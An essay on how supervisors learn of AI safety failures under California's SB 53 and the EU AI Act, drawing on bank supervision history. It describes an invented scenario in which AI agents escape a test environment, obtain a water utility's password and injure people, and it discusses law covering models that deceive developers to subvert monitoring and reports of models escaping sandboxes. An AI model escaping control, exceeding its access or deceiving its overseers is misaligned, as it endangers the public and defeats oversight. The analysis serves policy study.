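# How supervisors learn of problems under principles-based AI laws: incident reports, transparency reports and whistleblowers

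## Why broad safety duties depend on what the supervisor can see

Principles-based regulation sets broad duties or outcomes and lets the firm choose how to meet them, whereas a detailed rule specifies what the firm must do. Financial regulators made this approach familiar, and two recent laws, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, apply it to the companies that build the most capable AI models. Under such a law, the supervisor (the public authority that checks whether firms meet their duties) has to judge conduct that takes place almost entirely inside the firm. How well the duties work therefore depends a good deal on what the supervisor learns, and when.

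*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives California's building code as an example of a highly prescriptive standard, since it requires steps to be at most 7.5 inches high and at least 10 inches deep. An inspector or a homeowner can check whether a staircase complies with a tape measure. An outsider can't check compliance in this way with *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which requires companies offering the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". To judge that, the supervisor would have to know which tests the company ran and which it skipped, what the results were, who decided that they were good enough, and whether the safeguards described on paper actually worked. That information is in the company's internal records and in what its employees know.

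Some numerical rules are also hard to check from outside. Coverage under both AI laws depends partly on how much computation went into a model, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that verifying this figure may require someone to monitor the computing facilities. They also cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that many companies may conclude a law does not cover them if they are left to decide for themselves. Still, a supervisor checking a number knows which fact to look for, and one document may settle the matter, whereas deciding whether risk management is "adequate" requires judging it as a whole.

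Lawmakers accept this difficulty because nobody yet knows how to write an AI equivalent of the stair rule. The building code grew out of long trial and error, but methods for testing AI models were "nascent and ad hoc" in 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues. A law that named one test and one pass mark would be easy to enforce, but the test might measure the wrong thing within a year.

### What the two laws require

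Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass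 destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Large developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives incident reports, as well as regular confidential summaries of the risks from large developers' own use of their models. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

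SB 53 is principles-based in what it requires of a developer's safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, cybersecurity and internal governance, but the act sets no thresholds and names no safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its analysis *SB 53* that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. The act also contains no general duty to keep catastrophic risk low. Only in its introductory findings does the legislature say that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". The company must instead follow its own framework. A promise to run a named test before every release is therefore in effect a detailed rule, while a promise of safeguards "proportionate to the risk" adds another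 broad principle and makes the supervisor's job harder.

The EU AI Act states its duty more directly. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and whose reach or abilities could affect health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the law presumes a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure, and that the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Companies outside Europe are covered if they offer such a model on the EU market. Providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Commission's AI Office supervises them. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, though providers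 have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. The Commission's power to enforce the duties began in August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Here too the company fills in the content. Most of the detail comes from a voluntary Code of Practice, which a provider may follow to demonstrate compliance or replace with other means it can defend as adequate. Under the code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the company writes its own framework, sorts risks into tiers, adds safety margins and justifies its own criteria for an acceptable risk. It must then give the AI Office the unredacted framework. The code sets out in more detail than SB 53 how a company must reason about risk, but the company still decides how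 much risk is acceptable.

Both laws also contain ordinary rules. A California developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident (an event that SB 53 defines as reportable) to notify Cal OES, and 30 days to publish a material change to its framework. A provider in Europe has two weeks to tell the Commission that a model has crossed the computation threshold. The supervisor can decide whether a company has broken these rules without judging whether its safety measures are adequate. But the 15 days run from discovery, and the company knows before the supervisor does when that happened.

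### Four stages of a failure

A safety failure can pass through four stages: a weakness in safeguards, a near miss, an incident without injury, and serious harm. The following invented example illustrates them.

Suppose a company uses AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. Its framework commits it to an automated monitor that reads everything the agents do and halts any agent that tries to enter an outside system. In March an engineer updates the logging software, and the monitor stops receiving records of one type of network connection. No incident follows, and nobody notices the gap. This is a weakness because the safeguard no longer works as the framework describes, and it would take an hour to fix.

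In May an AI agent assigned to test software gets out of its test environment and obtains a password for a water utility's control system. An engineer investigating an unrelated slowdown notices the odd traffic and stops the agent before it uses the password. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

In July another agent takes the same route and uses the access. The pumps stop for six hours, but reserve tanks keep the taps running and nobody falls ill. In September an agent does this again and changes the chemical treatment of the water, seriously injuring 60 people.

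The line between a near miss and an incident without injury can blur, since the July outage was also a lucky escape from something worse. The useful difference is that people outside the company felt an effect in July, which gives the utility its own reason to investigate and perhaps call the authorities, while only the company could know that anything had happened in May.

A supervisor that learns of the broken monitor in March can insist on a repair that costs almost nothing. In May it can ask why the monitor missed the agent, and a competent answer would trace the failure to the software update. Asking in July would still leave time to protect the people who fall ill in September. If the supervisor hears nothing until September, it can investigate, seek a penalty and warn other companies that may have the same gap, but it is too late to prevent the 60 injuries.

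The threat of punishment can prevent some harm, because companies take care to avoid it, and SB 53 leaves a company's other legal liabilities in place alongside its penalties. But the act's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue (the EU's ceiling is much higher). The company in the example also did not know that its monitor had failed. The threat of a penalty could usefully have led it to check its monitors more often, but could not have made it repair a fault it had not found. If supervisors learn of problems mainly from completed disasters, dozens of people may die in a single event before supervisors learn of the problem that caused it.

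### Four channels

A supervisor can learn about a firm through four channels. The first is direct observation, in which the supervisor's own staff examine the firm, as bank examiners do. The second is routine reports, which arrive on a schedule or with each new product, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Examples include SB 53's transparency reports and confidential summaries, and the frameworks that European providers send to the AI Office. The third is event reports, which follow a particular occurrence. The fourth is insiders, meaning employees and others close to the firm who pass on what they have seen, with or without the firm's consent.

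Both routine reports and event reports are limited to what the firm has detected and chosen to write down. In March, the author of the company's risk summary would say in good faith that the monitor was working, and there would be no event report because no event had occurred. The May near miss would be recorded only if the engineer wrote it up and a manager recognised it as a safety matter rather than a networking fault.

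Bommasani and colleagues describe event reporting as "passive" and consider this an advantage, because an agency that waits for reports spends less than one that monitors companies continuously. They also warn that reporters must be equipped to notice the relevant events, and cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. The remedies they mention include safe harbors, which legally protect those who report, and confidential reporting like that used in American aviation.

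Such incentives can discourage a company from staying silent about a problem it knows of, but they do little when the company is unaware of the problem. Because of the broken monitor, there is no event report, the routine report is wrong, and potential whistleblowers have nothing to disclose. The four channels are therefore not four independent chances of catching a fault. Direct observation could still work in principle, because an examiner who asks the company to demonstrate the monitor, or compares its records with the raw network logs, could find the gap before anyone at the company has thought to look.

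### The case for "trust but verify"

California nonetheless had a considered argument for choosing a law that relies on the companies' own reports. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill on frontier models, and asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Bommasani and colleagues gave that advice in the California Report of June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill, but SB 53 cites it in its findings and follows many of its recommendations.

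The argument begins from the "evidence dilemma", a term from an earlier international scientific report on AI safety. Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may impose measures that prove useless, while those that wait for proof may have no time left to respond to a sudden advance. Bommasani and colleagues propose to escape the dilemma with policies that produce evidence: public disclosure, access for outside researchers, protection for whistleblowers and the reporting of harmful events. Disclosure comes early in this sequence because it commits the state to little and costs companies relatively little, as they already produce much of the information for their own use. Companies also had much room to improve, since major developers averaged 31% for disclosure about risk mitigation in a 2024 index of openness.

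"Trust" reflects that developers understand their models better than anyone else does. The report supports "verify" with examples from history. Tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements in 1954 that stressed uncertainty about smoking, while their private research confirmed the danger. Scientists at ExxonMobil forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy during years in which the company publicly treated such forecasts as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, and some commenters on their draft objected that AI companies are far more open than tobacco or oil companies ever were. That may be so, but the case for verification does not depend on companies lying, since the company with the broken monitor was sincere and its reports would still have misled readers.

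SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill required annual audits by outside firms starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed that requirement in response to opponents' concerns. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects some whistleblowers, but the ban can be enforced only if someone discovers that a statement is false or misleading.

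Defenders of the act can answer that it was meant only as a beginning. In *Trust but Verify*, a follow-up to the California Report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 "a critical first step" and say California will need to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. There is also more evidence than there was in June 2025. Singer and colleagues note that models have since exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. On this view the dilemma persists, because the technology keeps moving faster than the evidence about it, but the case for stopping at disclosure weakens as such events accumulate.

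The argument for disclosure also conflates designing policy with enforcing it, two uses of information that Bommasani and colleagues themselves list separately. A legislature deciding what to require next can work with late, incomplete reports, as long as they show the general pattern. The anonymised summary of incidents that Cal OES must produce every year from January 2027 suits that purpose well. Enforcement against a particular company requires more specific and timely information. For example, the supervisor can get the monitor repaired in March only if it knows about that company's monitor by then.

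## What close supervision gave financial regulators, and where it failed

Financial regulators faced this problem long before AI laws existed, and they dealt with it by sending staff into firms. From 2001 to 2013 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised British banks, insurers and investment firms under eleven Principles for Businesses, most of them a sentence long. One told firms to maintain adequate financial resources, and another to run their affairs responsibly, with adequate risk management systems. The legal scholar Julia Black writes in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010) that several thousand pages of rules supplemented the principles, but everyone read the rules in light of the principles. To judge whether a bank had met the principles, the FSA relied on close supervision, in which its staff stayed in contact with a firm, visited it, questioned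 its managers and read its internal records.

### How the FSA learned about firms

The FSA sorted firms by how much damage their failure would do and gave each "high-impact" firm a supervision team, led by a relationship manager who was the firm's usual point of contact. The team's main tool was a periodic risk assessment called ARROW. Supervisors visited the firm, interviewed its senior people and read the documents it supplied. An internal FSA panel reviewed their conclusions. The FSA then sent the firm a letter with the findings and, usually, a risk mitigation programme that listed what it had to put right. Full assessments could be up to three years apart, and between them the FSA expected the team to hold "close and continuous" meetings with the firm's managers.

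When the team lacked the time or skill to investigate something fully, the FSA could call in an expert. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allowed it to demand a report from a "skilled person", typically an accountancy or law firm that the FSA had approved, at the supervised firm's expense. This gave a small team access to specialists it could not have employed, but the team first had to suspect that something needed examining.

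Principle 11 required a firm to deal with its regulators in an open and cooperative way, and to disclose anything about itself of which the FSA would reasonably expect notice. This included matters that nobody at the FSA had thought to ask about. Many reporting duties cover only a list of events, so a firm's lawyers can conclude that a problem isn't on the list. The test under Principle 11 was what the regulator would want to know, so a near miss could count, and so could a plan that had not yet gone wrong. The FSA's successors still apply versions of the duty.

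Even a duty this broad would not have revealed the AI company's broken monitor, because nobody there knew it was broken. A firm also has to work out what the regulator would expect to be told, which is much easier if the two talk every month.

### Resident examiners in American banks

American bank supervisors go further and work inside the largest banks. *The Turner Review* (2009), which the FSA's chairman Adair Turner wrote after the financial crisis, compared supervision in four countries. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal supervisor of national banks, had more than 30 staff on site at any time at a bank the size of Citibank. Two other federal agencies added their own people. Even after the FSA had expanded its teams, Turner expected a major British bank to have 10 to 20 supervisors, none of them permanently on the premises.

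The two systems also differed in what supervisors read. American examiners test specific procedures down to individual loan files, and federal law allows national bank examiners to look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Suppose a bank reports that 2% of its business loans are in trouble. A supervisor who meets the head of lending can ask whether the figure is right, but the head of lending may mistakenly believe it is. An examiner can pull a hundred files and find that the bank has been lending struggling customers the money to pay their interest.

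Turner nonetheless argued against copying this model, because the US system had been "no more successful than the UK's approach in preventing bank failure", while Canada, whose methods resembled Britain's, and Spain, whose methods were closer to America's, had both suffered less from the banking crisis. The comparison shows that having many examiners on site is not enough to keep a banking system safe. But it is weak evidence on whether they help, since it covers four countries in a single crisis and those countries differed in many other ways. Turner pointed out that subprime loans made up around 20% of new American mortgages at the peak in 2006, against an estimated 2.5% of the Canadian market. He was also defending a budget that the FSA had already set.

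Some AI companies have recently let outside evaluators work on site in a similar way, but the evaluators lack a bank examiner's legal powers.

### Why principles need contact

Black distinguishes "formal" from "substantive" principles-based regulation. In the formal kind, principles dominate the rulebook but may not change how the regulator deals with firms. In the substantive kind, the regulator and the firm repeatedly reason together about what a principle is for and how it applies to the case at hand. Black calls these exchanges regulatory conversations. They require the firm to think through how the principle applies and the regulator to give clear guidance.

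These conversations also give the regulator information about the firm. A bank that asks whether "adequate" risk management allows it to fund mortgages with three-month loans has told the regulator how it funds its mortgages. Without the conversation, the firm decides alone what the principle requires and reports that it has complied, and the regulator has nothing to check that claim against. SB 53 has the formal part of this arrangement, but it does not set up supervisory visits in which such conversations could take place.

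Contact with a firm also helps the regulator decide how to treat it. Black cites the legal scholar Robert Baldwin's argument that negotiation over principles suits firms that know their duties and intend to meet them, while ill-informed and ill-intentioned firms need precise rules and a more targeted approach. The regulator has to know which kind of firm it is dealing with, and it can't reliably learn this from the firm's published documents.

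Black argues that principles-based regulation cannot last if regulators punish every minor infraction, because firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves. Firms would probably also stop raising awkward questions. Close supervision therefore needs some restraint in enforcement to keep firms candid, and that restraint can turn into deference. An earlier paper, *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black 2008), calls trust the ultimate paradox because principles-based regulation can help to create trust, but only if the core elements of trust already exist. Black records that, after the crisis, critics blamed the approach for relying too much on firms to behave responsibly.

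Cristie Ford, a Canadian legal scholar, drew a more hopeful lesson in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010). She still thought the approach could work if the regulator had enough staff, expertise and access to information to act as a counterweight to the industry. On this account, the crisis discredited unsupervised principles more than the principles-based approach itself. Britain's two best-known bank failures of the period test that view, because the FSA barely supervised one of the banks and supervised the other much as it had intended to.

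### Northern Rock: the visits that did not happen

The mortgage bank Northern Rock grew quickly by borrowing in the wholesale money markets, where financial institutions lend to one another, often for short periods. Its competitors relied more on savers' deposits. When the markets seized up in August 2007, Northern Rock could not renew its borrowing. In September the Bank of England stepped in as lender of last resort, and customers queued to withdraw their savings in the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The House of Commons *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* held the directors chiefly responsible and called their business model reckless.

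About eighteen months before the run on Northern Rock, an FSA panel decided that the bank merited the lightest supervision available. The panel lengthened the gap between major risk reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The FSA's internal auditors later reconstructed what supervisors had done, and *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) gives their figures. Between January 2005 and 9 August 2007, supervisors held eight close and continuous meetings with the bank: none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the seven took place on a single day and two were telephone calls, so supervisors held these meetings on no more than four days in over two and a half years. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings over the same part of 2007 alone.

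Northern Rock was also the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme. Until February 2007, its supervisors worked in teams that mainly handled insurance companies, and three heads of department in turn were responsible for the bank during the period the auditors examined.

Little of what supervisors learned reached the people who made decisions. Key meetings went unrecorded, according to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*, a trade-press report. According to a trade-press column reposted by EMAG, a campaign group for policyholders of the insurer Equitable Life, the panel that met in February 2006 received supervisors' conclusions from their meetings with Northern Rock, but no record of what anyone had said there. The column also reports that for the five meetings of April 2007, the auditors found little more than agendas and one typed record. A reviewer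 with only the conclusions could not tell whether a supervisor had asked about funding and received a good answer, or had never asked.

Northern Rock depended on wholesale markets far more than other banks did, and anyone could see this fatal weakness. But the FSA did not require supervisors to give its risk panels developed financial analysis, so, as Moore points out, the panel had no comparison with other lenders. In *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, an announcement published with a summary of the audit in March 2008, the FSA admitted four failings: too little engagement with the bank, too few staff on the case, too little oversight by managers and not making proper use of "all available risk information". The auditors found that Northern Rock was an extreme case and did not represent how the FSA generally supervised high-impact firms.

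The FSA's board said it was "by no means the case" that better supervision would have changed the outcome for the bank, and the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, called the question impossible to judge. Although the board had an obvious interest in saying so, its view is plausible for the summer of 2007, when the bank had already built its business on borrowed money and the markets it borrowed from were about to close. But a supervisor who had challenged that reliance on borrowing in early 2006 would have had more than a year to make the bank borrow for longer terms or hold more cash.

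### Royal Bank of Scotland: supervision that went to plan

Turner told members of parliament that the next British failures had a different cause. In evidence that appears in the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009), he described the supervision of the bank HBOS as "a competent execution" of a philosophy that was "in retrospect, mistaken". The FSA reached a similar conclusion about its supervision of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), into which the government had put £45.5 billion to keep it from collapsing. The FSA's report, *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), found that, with one exception, the faults lay in the FSA's approach and not in how staff had carried it out.

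Supervisors wanted to know whether the RBS board ever stood up to a dominant chief executive. They did not have the full packs of management information that went to directors. From 2004 to 2007 they asked for one-to-one meetings with the non-executive directors, but RBS resisted, agreeing only to meetings with its chairman and the head of its audit committee. Supervisors met a group of non-executives without managers present in January 2006 and again in March 2007. They also received assurances that the directors did challenge management, and were given one example, a reorganisation of the retail business. The FSA's letters to RBS in 2006 and 2007 described its governance as effective. The reviewers judged that supervisors had "at best, an imperfect basis" for saying so.

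Another weakness was that the FSA had too few people to examine a bank's control systems in detail without specific evidence of a problem, even though a detailed review was one of the few ways to find problems early. Before the crisis, its team supervising RBS learned of no specific, material failure in the bank's controls, so it carried out no intensive review. In April 2007 an internal panel decided that risk management was not a high priority for that year's assessment. The supervisors therefore missed significant flaws in how the bank's trading and lending division reported its risks, tested itself against bad markets and checked the prices of its assets.

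A firm could appear to follow sound procedures while learning little from them. In 2007 RBS joined a contested takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and the deal contributed heavily to RBS's failure. Supervisors could see that the RBS board had met many times, hired investment bankers and heard the results of its checks on ABN AMRO. But the information ABN AMRO gave RBS in April 2007 consisted of "two lever arch folders and a CD". RBS's own account was incomplete because it knew so little about what it was buying.

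The Turner Review traces these gaps to the FSA's old philosophy, which held that a firm's managers could judge the risks in its business better than any regulator could. Supervisors therefore checked whether systems and processes were properly defined, and rarely questioned whether the business itself was safe. An AI supervisor who checks that a safety framework covers every required topic would repeat this approach.

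The FSA replaced its earlier approach with what it called intensive supervision. It cut the maximum gap between full assessments from three years to two, with a shorter gap for especially risky firms. It also hired 280 more staff, demanded far more data on how easily banks could meet sudden withdrawals, and told supervisors to challenge business models. Compliance Monitor's *Enhanced supervision now business as usual* describes a "compulsory and irreducible" minimum for high-impact firms: an annual meeting with senior management and another with the external auditors, for which firms had to supply board reports and the auditors' letter to management. Earlier, supervisors at RBS had worked without the full board packs.

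The FSA could quickly increase its contact with a bank when it wanted to. Rod Kent, former chairman of the mortgage bank Bradford & Bingley, told the Treasury Committee that from October 2007 his bank often reported to the FSA daily, particularly on its liquidity. The government still nationalised the bank in September 2008. By the time the daily reports began, the bank's loans and funding were already in place, and the markets it depended on were in trouble.

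### Silicon Valley Bank: problems on file

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, failed in March 2023 although its supervisors had documented many of its problems. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. They took out over $40 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next.

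Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review that appeared seven weeks later. In announcing it, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's directors and managers first. It also said that its own supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and that when they did identify vulnerabilities, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them.

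The details in Barr's review suggest that the failure to act was the larger failure. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. Examiners had noted weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 assessments, but they issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. They began work on an enforcement agreement in the summer of 2022 and had not delivered it by the following March. Barr's review faulted a culture in which supervisors kept gathering evidence and looking for consensus. Access to more information can make this problem worse, because supervisors can always request another document before deciding.

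Barr also wrote in his covering letter, quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, that a shift in supervisory policy had "impeded effective supervision", in part by reducing standards. Supervisors in Britain had also been encouraged to be less strict. The FSA's report on RBS refers to frequent political demands to spare firms "unnecessary" burdens, and to a June 2005 letter in which the FSA's chairman assured the prime minister that the FSA applied only a fraction of the American level of resources to its largest banks. Even with good access, examiners will hesitate to press a finding if they expect their superiors to back the bank.

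The Federal Reserve had recorded 31 separate weaknesses at the bank, but that is different from seeing that two or three of them together could destroy it in a couple of days. The FSA had a similar difficulty with Northern Rock, where the facts about funding were available but no one put them together. Still, a supervisor can at least be held to account for what it has on file, whereas at RBS there was no finding to act on.

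The distinction matters for AI because under SB 53 one agency receives incident reports and another can seek penalties. A report that arrives on time may still stay with the first agency, which cannot seek penalties. Regulators can also be slow to act on warnings from employees, as well as on examiners' reports. At Wells Fargo, employees' warnings reached a regulator years before it took serious action.

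### Does examination change what banks do?

Case studies of failed banks leave out the banks that supervision kept out of trouble. To measure the effect of supervision, a researcher needs to compare similar banks that received different amounts of it for reasons unrelated to risk. Such cases are rare because supervisors spend more time on the banks that worry them.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) examines a sudden loss of supervisors for American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mainly made home loans. Regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised the thrifts. In September 1983 the bank for the ninth district, which covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, moved from Little Rock to Dallas at short notice, officially for better transport links. It offered employees meagre relocation packages,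 and 37 of the 48 in its supervision division resigned. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them. Examinations per thrift fell by 28%, and many of the remaining examinations lasted less than a day, when several days had been normal.

The rules on what thrifts could do stayed the same as elsewhere, so the change in supervision could be studied separately from the law. Kandrac and Schlusche tracked the share of each thrift's assets in riskier property investments, such as commercial real estate and construction loans, and compared the ninth district with the rest of the country:

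effect = (change in the ninth district) − (change in other districts)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that touched all thrifts, such as interest rates. It is valid only if the riskier share would otherwise have changed in parallel in the two groups, as it had in the year before the move. On average, that share rose by about 5 percentage points more in the ninth district, or about 3.5 points after adjustment for local economies and the condition of each thrift. By the end of 1985 the gap exceeded 7 points. The average thrift's net worth was about 3.5% of its assets, so modest losses on the extra loans could have made many thrifts insolvent.

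Texas and Louisiana had an oil boom and then a bust, which could have explained the effect. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas, where oil mattered little, with neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district, and the effect remained. It also remained when they excluded Texas. Commercial banks in the same area, which had a different supervisor, showed no such rise. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reports that affected thrifts were more likely to fail and that their failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent ones.

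This is strong evidence that supervision restrains risk, but weaker evidence that it helps regulators learn of problems, because the thrift system split the work between examiners and supervisors. Examiners collected facts from the books but couldn't demand corrections. Supervisors judged the quality of a thrift's loans and managers and pressed its directors to change course. Because of the move, the ninth district lost most of its supervisors at once, while fewer examiners left. This weakened its ability to correct problems more than its ability to find them. Thrifts may also have taken more risk simply because they knew that a visit was unlikely.

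The end of the episode supports the same conclusion. Early in 1986 the other districts promised 250 staff for a six-week campaign of examinations in the ninth district. These visiting staff had none of what economists call soft information, the unwritten knowledge of a firm and its people that builds up through long contact, but the growth in risky lending still stopped. Familiarity was evidently not essential, though Kandrac and Schlusche think it might have made the effect larger. Largely because of what the visitors found, staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice, and enforcement actions rose 76% above the previous year's level. But the visitors brought authority as well as new scrutiny, and the data cannot show which of the two made the thrifts stop.

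The thrift study compares ordinary supervision with almost none. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) tested whether more supervision helps banks that already receive some. They used records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spend their hours. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district receive extra attention because of their rank, and some districts have more large banks than others. A bank that ranks third in its district might rank tenth in another. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser could therefore match top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts and received fewer hours.

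The top-ranked banks held safer loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less, which counts against the common complaint that close supervision holds firms back. According to Kandrac and Schlusche's summary, an earlier version of the study found that the more closely supervised banks set aside similar reserves for bad loans even though fewer of their borrowers fell behind, which suggests greater caution. The method depends on the matched banks being alike in every other way that matters, but the biggest bank in an area may differ in other ways, such as getting more press attention.

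Hours also measure effort, so an hour an examiner spends discovering a hidden loss counts the same as an hour spent persuading a chief executive to deal with a loss they both already knew about. Neither study can therefore show how much of the benefit would remain if a supervisor received the same facts in a written report and never visited. Both studies could at least measure risk from standard accounts that thousands of banks had filed for years, but frontier developers file nothing comparable about the safety of their models.

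## Which AI incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

Cal OES has no examiners inside AI companies, so it depends on the companies to report their own failures. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report every critical safety incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines that term as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and a death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)
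- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

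A single injury, even a minor one, satisfies the categories on weights and loss of control. The category on catastrophic risk requires a disaster, but property damage above $1 billion is enough, even if nobody is hurt. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, therefore count three of the four categories as requiring actual harm. They argue that if companies report only massive damage or loss of life, the government learns little that it would not know anyway. This claim is slightly too strong, because officials might know that people had died without knowing that an AI model was involved.

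In the invented case of the AI agents and the water utility, the company would first have to report to Cal OES in September, after 60 people had suffered serious injuries. It would not have to report the broken monitor in March or the agent that obtained the utility's password in May. The July outage would also fall outside the definition, because it injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion.

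Only the deception category can cover an event before it does any damage, and the event must meet all of the category's conditions. The model must deceive its own developer, so tricking a customer or an outside website does not count. Behaviour during a test can count unless the test was designed to provoke it. The episode must also show a greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. When Arnold and Llerena applied these conditions to a real breach in July 2026, they thought the risk condition would be the hardest to satisfy. They also object that a company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the public is in more danger, until someone has investigated. A report is meant to prompt that investigation, but the act makes reporting depend on what the investigation finds.

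This category is easy to overlook. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, described the duty as limited to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident. It also covers less powerful models and includes thefts of model weights that lead only to property damage or loss. This definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not expand what the company must report. A security engineer could therefore qualify for protection because their job is to prevent thefts that the company would not have to report to Cal OES.

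### When the deadlines start

A developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES, but the act does not define discovery. The period might start when employees learn the facts, or only when the company concludes that those facts meet the legal definition, which could be weeks later. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) suggests the later date, because it describes California as requiring a report only when an incident has "definitively taken place". Under that reading, a company that investigates slowly would have more time to report. Large developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they identify incidents, but the act sets no standard for how thoroughly they must look for them.

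If the developer finds that such an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, within 24 hours. That authority need not be Cal OES, which may not learn of the incident until the ordinary report arrives.

The 24-hour duty applies only if the danger comes from a critical safety incident, and under most of the categories an event becomes one only after it has done harm. If an agent held a utility's password and was about to use it, the danger would be obvious, but the duty would not apply unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the act describes. The duty fits continuing harm better, for example when a first poisoning is likely to lead to a second. A responsible company would presumably call the police in either case.

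All frontier developers must report incidents, but SB 53's penalty for failing to do so applies only to large ones.

### What Cal OES receives

The report can be short. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The company doesn't have to explain the cause or describe its response. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

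Members of the public can use the same reporting route. A business that found an AI agent in its network could write to Cal OES even if the developer did not report it. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. An outsider would also struggle to explain why an event qualifies when that depends on the developer's internal records.

Incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors can't obtain them by request. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to forward a report to the Attorney General, although only the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

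From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Cal OES would have almost nothing to describe after a year with many near misses but no qualifying incident. If only one or two companies had reported incidents, it would have to keep the report vague to avoid identifying them.

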